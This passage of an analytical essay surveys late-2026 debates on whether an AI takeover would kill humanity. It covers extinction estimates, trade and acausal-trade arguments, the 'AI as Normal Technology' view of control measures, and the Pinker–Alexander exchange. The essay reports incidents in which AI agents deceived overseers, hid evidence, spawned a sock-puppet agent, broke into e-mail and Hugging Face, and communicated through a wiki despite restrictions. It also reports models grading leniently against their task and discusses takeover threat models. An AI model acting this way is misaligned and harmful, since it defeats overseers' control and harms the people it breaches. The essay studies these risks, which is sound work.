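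The kinds of survival that take the fewest resources could be grim. An AI might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

### Why an AI might pay

An AI that took over might spare people because it cared about them a little for their own sake. Christiano thinks AIs will acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that there are many ways for them to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. He could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that an AI would care this much, but not 10 per cent.

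An AI might also keep people alive for trade. People would have little to offer a superintelligence themselves, but others might pay it to spare them. If the AI later met aliens who cared about human survival, for example, it could sell them the humans it had kept alive. Greenblatt thinks that some such beings very probably exist and that only a small fraction of them would need to pay. Soares concedes that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

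In some of the proposed trades, called acausal trades, the parties need no contact because each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Christiano suggested that a civilisation that valued its own survival could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had won a real war might then spare the losers in case it was in such a simulation. Soares replied that one theory of this type had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

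Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on trade. In his notes, he gave about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive, from any source, to keep people alive. In a later comment, he gave only about a 35 per cent chance that it would care enough for its own reasons. Trade would have to provide a motive in roughly three-quarters of the remaining cases (50 ÷ 65) to reach 85 per cent. He puts the chance that trade would work at about 75 per cent, but only if the AI takes such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

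A commenter doubted that the buyers would want what we want, since some might prefer humanity frozen in pristine condition or kept in a pleasant zoo. The commenter added that a stored copy of humanity would give the AI something to sell to almost any of them. Greenblatt answered that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to treat people in a way those people considered as bad as death. Nobody knows whether there are any bidders, so his 75 per cent figure is much harder to check than a claim about how training shapes an AI.

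### Whether slight care would be enough

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if that care has to survive the AI becoming extremely capable and thinking its values through. He considers it moderately likely that an AI will care about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

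An AI might also kill people even if sparing them required only a tiny share of its resources. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it can use. This AI would give up at most 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. The reader thought people would survive in this case, but another commenter noted that even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If sparing people meant giving up that many stars, the AI would kill them all unless it valued each life at more than 12 stars.

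Greenblatt describes a different kind of care, in which the AI sets aside a small share of its resources regardless of how much that share could achieve. He thinks people often behave like this. Few, for instance, would exterminate a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. One critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this human insensitivity to scale. Greenblatt replied that an advanced mind could care about more than how matter ends up arranged.

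The critics are right that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would use only a tiny share of the universe, since even that share is enormous. But their near-certainty about extinction depends on something like the assumption that it would weigh every galaxy against every human life, and they haven't shown that it would.

Another objection is that if an AI respected the wishes of weaker beings at all, developers would already have solved most of the alignment problem and could simply strengthen that tendency. The Redwood reader similarly thought that alignment good enough to produce real care would have prevented the takeover. For this and other reasons, the reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

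However, an AI would have to care about people much more to refrain from taking over than to leave them alive afterwards. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive could still seize power to get the rest. Similarly, the AI in Thorstad's example, which puts too little weight on human freedom, would prefer people to stay alive but would still take control of them.

Experiments can partly test whether AIs care about others. Some models graded transcripts more generously to spare the transcripts' authors from punishment. This put someone else's welfare ahead of the task, which is at least the kind of behaviour such concern would produce. Stronger evidence would be AIs consistently making small sacrifices to respect the wishes of people who could not reward or punish them. Even that would not show whether the concern would persist in a far more capable system.

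### How billions could still die

Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI takeover could kill an enormous number of people. An AI might kill during the conflict or carry out threats to make people back down. It might also kill afterwards to stop people from resisting, or because it could not otherwise be sure they were harmless.

Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all in case they built a rival superintelligence. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent police officers to each person would take only a small share of the AI's resources. That seems right for a very powerful AI. A weaker AI would find guarding people harder, so it would have more reason to kill them. The first AI able to take over could therefore be more likely to kill people than a later, much stronger one, though the RAND team's findings suggest that the first AI would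 struggle to kill everyone.

Greenblatt compares AI takeovers with human coups, which are often bloodless because violence provokes opposition. His critics answered that coup leaders want living subjects and trading partners, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. But before it had those robots, an AI would have the same reason as a human plotter to avoid alarming people. Many rogue AIs would make mass killing more likely, because only one of them would need to benefit from, say, a pandemic. Even failed takeover attempts could kill many people.

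So far, AIs in conflict with people have relied on deception. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's account of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support it, and broke into the maintainer's e-mail. The agent had no means of violence, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would have used violence if it could.

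Industrial growth could kill people even if the AI cared slightly about them. An impatient AI might be unwilling to delay growth by even a month to save them. Rival AIs might be in a race, where any that slowed down would lose a large share of everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might also never get round to saving people, just as organisations rarely attend to their smallest priorities. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that an AI that cared slightly about people would fail to save them for reasons like these.

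In his notes, he also considers AIs that want to kill people or change them against their will, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training. The table gives his estimates, which all assume that misaligned AI has already taken over.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| Taking and keeping power (if industrial growth has not caused extinction) | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
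| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The average death toll combines the takeovers that kill everyone with the rest, in which he expects about 35 per cent of people to die:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

With 8 billion people alive, that means about 4 billion deaths on average. Greenblatt later put the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, up from his earlier estimate. He counts people as dead if an AI scans their brains or drastically changes their personalities without consent, unless they would accept it on reflection. Someone with a narrower definition of death could expect the same future but report fewer deaths.

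Christiano gave a similar figure in 2023. He thought a takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths, and that 99 per cent was far too high.

These totals depend heavily on whether an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people. Greenblatt multiplies his 85 per cent chance that it would by an 80 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough, which gives a chance of about 70 per cent that the AI protects people from industrial growth. If the first number were 12 per cent, in line with the Redwood reader's estimate, the result would be about 10 per cent. Disagreement over the first number could account for almost all the difference between Greenblatt and Soares.

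### Survival on an AI's terms

On a page of the book's companion website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone. They do not mean the book's title to express complete certainty. They compare it to warning a friend that he will die if he drinks poison. A brilliant doctor might save him but leave him paralysed from the neck down, and that possibility is no reason to drink it. They think most of the unlikely futures in which people survive would still be catastrophic.

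Greenblatt largely agrees that survivors would have lost control of their future and that the future would probably be much worse as a result. He says people should act much the same whether they think extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent likely. Christiano likewise considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

Whether a takeover would kill people still matters for honesty. A commenter under Soares's post argued that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that they will almost certainly die, if this is false, would mislead them even if it led them to support a sensible policy. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and said that every future he found plausible for humanity after such a takeover was one he would call death.

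Christiano has doubts about extinction, but when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he warned that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*.

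He sounded more worried in November, when he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as possible. He considered it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

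A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of takeover in the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

On Greenblatt's estimates, the dispute over step 6 makes little difference to the overall danger. If the chance of takeover within three years is 50 per cent, as Christiano fears for an unrestrained race, and a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of extinction from a takeover is 12.5 per cent. If every takeover killed everyone, it would be 50 per cent. In both cases the chance that humans lose control is 50 per cent, and on Greenblatt's averages a person alive today would have about a one in four chance of dying as a result.

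That helps to explain why Christiano also said in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Suppose the leading cause of death, either heart disease or cancer, would otherwise account for a quarter of their deaths. AI would be a more likely cause if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of killing them. If about half of people die after a takeover, the chance of takeover must be above 40 per cent. His remark is therefore consistent with about a 50 per cent chance of takeover, but it would be hard to justify from his September estimates unless most of the danger lay more than three years away.

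Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, made a broader forecast that month on X. He was responding to the AI Futures Project's new timelines, according to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). Shlegeris saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that misalignment would stop people from living normally within a year. He included death and enslavement, as well as collateral damage such as the release of biological weapons or the start of major wars. His 20 per cent covers more than takeover or extinction, so it does not conflict with Christiano's figure of about 10 per cent for takeover over roughly the same period.

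## The view of AI as a normal technology

Forecasts of an AI takeover within a few years assume that AI will soon be far more capable than people (step 1) and that it could use this ability to take control of the world (step 5). The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want governments to disregard extinction probabilities, reject both assumptions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

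In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and don't assign it a probability. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

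### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, which people and firms then adopt. Organisations, habits and laws slowly change to make good use of the products. On this account, benefits and harms come mainly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not have sudden effects outside it.

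Even the step from method to product can be slow. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which improved the cars further, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe on real roads at every stage. In many other jobs, people rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI might have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

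AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

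"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

According to the essay, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

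*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes that adoption will be slow and that progress has "speed limits". Electricity is an imperfect precedent, because a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do. The extinction argument also doesn't require widespread adoption, because an AI inside one company could try to seize power while most hospitals were still using old software. Slow adoption would still offer some protection, because it would prolong AI's dependence on human workers.

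### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An accountant may know how to empty a client's bank account but be unable to do it without a password and a second signature. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could keep power from a very capable AI, so they rely on alignment to make it use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is unreliable but people can limit the power of even very capable systems.

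Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow many methods of controlling AI from other fields. Auditors can examine a system before a company deploys it, and automatic circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

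They also expect market forces to encourage caution, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, the most careful of the self-driving companies they compare, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media companies had much weaker incentives to be careful, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap in a case against step 5, because the armed forces are where an AI trying to coerce people would most easily find the means.

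"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that humans owe their power more to tools than to their brains. It therefore compares AI with people who use AI, and denies that AI will be meaningfully more capable than such people. It accepts that machines win easily where speed is decisive, as in chess, but predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

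Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for success in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant teams with training, good data and fairly simple computer tools, not the unaided brain. They think such teams can extract almost all the obtainable information about an election.

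That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but their comparison has another weakness. If a team relies on AI for most of its thinking, its strength depends on the AI's loyalty. If the AI were one of Alexander's sleeper agents, the people trying to restrain it could not use its abilities.

### Misalignment as one engineering problem among others

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will cause accidents, that criminals will misuse it and that some systems will pursue the wrong objective. Their example of a wrong objective is an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly, hitting the same targets to score points. They also accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

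They call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved which. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because no observation available now could resolve it. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be important, because further research could show that the danger is much greater than it first appeared.

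The main reason for optimism in "AI as Normal Technology" is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

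An AI that was only pretending to be aligned would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AIs to catch it lying. They can also put defences outside the AI, so that safety doesn't depend on its motives. For example, a marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive e-mail, so e-mail filters protect people better than training the model to refuse. Similar defences would hinder a misaligned AI.

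Even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not solve it in time. External defences work best against an AI that is not much cleverer than the people and systems guarding against it, so this part of the case depends on the earlier claim that AI won't greatly surpass people who use AI.

The 2026 incidents also count against Kapoor and Narayanan's central claim, in their 2025 guide, that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other tests in which OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between computer security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see the incidents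 mainly as a crisis for alignment. Better isolation would probably have prevented much of the harm, as their approach implies. But a leading AI company failed to isolate its agents even though it had every reason to, which is less reassuring.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the main points on which the two sides agreed and what they left open.

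| Subject | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | How soon this period will end |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be a normal technology | Whether companies can build it in a laboratory or need slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI could beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
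| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether such faults will last five to ten years or much longer |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would lead to an explosion in capability |

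Both sides also thought AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that today's systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They supported independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AIs will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, so they don't dispute step 3 in its modest form. They disagree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, mainly about strong AGI. Those three gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if companies did develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They would then need a different argument for thinking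 that people could stay in control.

### Doubts about speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams shares much of their scepticism but concedes more to the other side. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes people who expect superintelligence as predicting that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale.

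Williams thinks the best objections only give reasons to expect slower and smaller changes. Self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and its effects may be more gradual. He starts from the premises that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and that changes this large and fast almost never happen. But he knows of no decisive objection, so he thinks sceptics have to accept that the believers may be right, and that collective decisions should give this possibility a lot of weight.

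His concession matters because the extinction argument has no deadline. If superintelligence took 30 years instead of three, people would have longer to solve alignment, but steps 3 to 6 could still follow. A limit on scale would be a stronger objection, because a superintelligence brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at politics or war might never get past step 5.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that AI faces limits of this second kind. He thinks the need for experiments, missing knowledge and human institutions all restrict what intelligence can achieve. For example, a superintelligence might design a much better drug trial, but it would still have to wait ten years to see how patients were doing after ten years. Ball complains that many people who worry about AI answer every question about what a superintelligence could do by pointing out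 that it is a superintelligence.

The complaint applies to the comparison with Stockfish, which assumes that a way to win exists. But limits on discovery matter less if an AI can use things that already exist, such as pathogens, weapons and money. Taking over would also require less new science than killing every survivor, so Ball's argument counts more against extinction than against AI catastrophes in general. He considers extinction highly unlikely but takes the broader risk of catastrophe seriously.

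He also doesn't expect AI research itself to be slow. In February 2026 he wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that leading American companies were starting to automate much of their research. He expected each company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AIs making up the vast majority.

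### The record by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis does not predict slow progress in capability. They wrote in their guide that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, just as disappointment with the model GPT-5 should not have persuaded anyone of it. Most news about AI therefore does not count against the thesis, which also makes it harder to test. Some of their more specific expectations are easier to check, and several have held up poorly.

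METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Williams reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019, but has doubled every three to four months since 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, the length grows a little over threefold in a year, while with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months it grows tenfold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The joint statement had said that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Either that was wrong, or strong AGI is closer than Narayanan and Kapoor believed.

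In September 2025 they also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. That is no longer accurate, because AI is already speeding up its own development substantially. Anthropic's rate of progress has nearly doubled, which METR attributes mostly to AI. This is not an explosion, and it fits the original essay's prediction that automation of AI research would increase gradually.

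In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation also looks too cautious. By September 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the work, so Claude did not make the discovery entirely alone. Even so, hardly anyone who in 2025 expected slow progress would have predicted the proof.

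These proofs are weaker evidence about the limits that Narayanan, Kapoor and Ball have in mind. Mathematics is more like chess than medicine here, because a computer can check every step of a proof and a mathematician needs no patients, factories or permits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is growing. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

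The claims about slow adoption have held up better, although much of the data is old. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures show that access to AI does not guarantee heavy use, but they don't measure how quickly people adopted the much better systems of 2026.

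More recent evidence is mixed. Todd noted that AI had not had large economic effects, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but $100 billion a year is still less than 0.1% of world output.

Kokotajlo's record also supports the distinction between AI's capabilities and its social effects, since it suggests that someone can predict one well and the other poorly. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

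For the extinction argument, though, the most important adopters are the AI companies. They do not need a regulator's approval to use AI to write code or run experiments, and their staff are keen to use it. Adoption could therefore be slow in hospitals and courts but very fast in the one industry that determines when step 1 happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to this possibility. In 2025 they already conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he said he was not very worried about it. He and Kapoor still think that AI cannot remove the obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. If reviewers began to accept the agents' research papers while factories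 and hospitals changed little, both sides would be partly right. The danger would then depend on how much power an AI could gain from inside a few data centres.

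## Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and Timothy Gowers on extinction in 2026

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubts both that AI will become clever enough to overpower humanity and that it would want to. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), because he thinks formal debates reward put-downs and reduce complex questions to two sides. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". Alexander answered Pinker's arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026) and called his public writing about AI dishonourable. In November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026).

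The November reply opens with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe they have solved alignment. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker points out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors considered most likely, was then about six weeks away. They meant the arrival of very advanced AI, and the passage he quotes puts the deaths three years later. He also gives Alexander's probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three, combining a recent estimate with an older, higher one.

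### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

Pinker first argues in his letter that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power. He says they put animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on one scale, then extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it needs knowledge it can get only by observing the world and doing experiments.

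Pinker's research on verbs may explain his view of intelligence. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna about his earlier debate with Aaronson, a computer scientist, makes this connection. Pinker proposed that English speakers form "walked" by applying a rule but retrieve "went" from memory. If even the past tense takes two mechanisms, it seems odd to describe a whole mind by a single quantity.

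Alexander replies that his case requires nothing so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below human level.

He also argues that intelligence does behave somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, or the general factor. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

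These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three generations of an AI model.

| Task | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 60 | 95 |
| Writing | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Political manipulation | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The three scores rise together so closely that a statistician would find a strong general factor, yet the third model is still very bad at political manipulation. A general factor helps predict which of two systems will do better at a task, but not whether either will do it well. More computing power and training data could also improve many separate abilities at once, even if each had its own mechanism.

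Pinker's account is not very reassuring either, because the extinction argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, have to excel only at some tasks that bring power. An AI that was brilliant at hacking, persuasion and weapons design would be a threat even if it was bad at other things. Pinker therefore needs a reason to expect AI to remain weak at those tasks in particular, and his general point that minds are better at some tasks than others doesn't provide one.

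Pinker's point about knowledge is better. An AI can't work out how a new virus spreads through a city by thinking alone if it has no data on similar viruses. This makes it less likely that a superintelligence could invent a new way to kill everyone and be sure that it would work the first time. But MIRI already concedes that needing to run experiments would slow a superintelligence down, so Pinker is wrong if he thinks the argument assumes "perfect omniscience".

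A related argument is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The writer Richard Hanania made it in an article that led to an e-mail exchange with Pinker, which Hanania later published in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. If the argument is right, a mind far cleverer than ours might make only slightly better decisions. Slightly better decisions can still add up over a long contest. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. But a takeover might not give an AI that many chances, because people could shut it down after it lost an early round.

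### Pinker's forecasts of AI progress

Alexander also accuses Pinker of assuming at every stage that AI was about as good as it would get. The table compares the expectations he attributes to Pinker with what happened.

| Year | Pinker's expectation, according to Alexander | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was | Every later generation of GPT models was more capable |
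| 2022 | Larger models would not overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two | GPT-4 could do such sums, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | The length of software tasks that AI can complete, as METR measures it, has kept doubling, and faster than before |

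Alexander slightly overstates his case. Someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve, so Pinker's 2023 remark doesn't show that he expected progress to stop. But Pinker was wrong even about the rate. In the same interview he noted that the AI of the day couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon. By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

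How much this damages his argument depends on whether the forecasts followed from it. The 2022 forecast apparently did. If every ability needs its own mechanism, there is little reason to expect a larger model of the same design to gain the abilities it lacks, yet larger models kept gaining them. That is good evidence against a strict version of Pinker's view, in which engineers would have to build each mechanism separately. It is not evidence against his claim that a mind needs observations and experiments to learn about the world. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem required neither, because it is pure mathematics.

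Pinker could have used the same premises to make a more modest forecast that AI would improve quickly wherever it could practise easily and check its answers, and more slowly elsewhere. The record up to late 2026 fits that forecast fairly well. The forecast would look doubtful if AI became as good at running a company or a military campaign as it is at mathematics, without much practice at either.

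### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

Pinker's other main argument is about motives. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he first set out his scepticism at length, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because natural selection, which is a competition, produced both. An engineered machine would not have that history, so Pinker saw no reason to expect it to want to rule anyone.

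Pinker's premise is almost the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker soundly infers from it that a superintelligence need not be a tyrant, and Bostrom that it need not be kind, so the premise alone can't settle whether AI will be dangerous.

Bostrom adds instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power because it helps with other goals, much as a person with no interest in money may save for a house. Pinker's point about natural selection doesn't answer this, because such an AI would not need an inherited drive for power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not evolved to fight for status, yet they still took access that nobody had given them.

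A better defence of Pinker's conclusion is Thorstad's point that an agent can find power useful but care more about other things. This moves the dispute from the nature of intelligence to what training makes an AI care about. Pinker is right that intelligence alone does not make a system want to rule. But developers reward AIs for completing difficult tasks despite obstacles, which can include people.

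Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. The example makes the fear sound sillier than it is, because MIRI's main worry is not an AI that takes a foolish order literally. In the *AI 2027* ending, the AI kills people because they are in its way, not because it is following a foolish order.

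Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how long AI will depend on people, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on their exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Pinker thinks AI's need for human-made chips and electricity helps protect against an apocalypse, as do Richards and colleagues in their *Noema* essay. Alexander expects people to hand over control of such supplies.

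Robbins also reports that Pinker dismisses probabilities of extinction as "moods with decimal points". That fairly describes how some people arrive at them, but it applies equally to confidence that the probability is close to zero.

### What Pinker grants

Pinker accepts that AI poses dangers. The subtitle of his September letter calls them real and says only that "doomerism" may be counterproductive, and the subtitle of his November reply distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Robbins finds that he and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's proposed safeguards include making companies legally liable for the harm their systems do.

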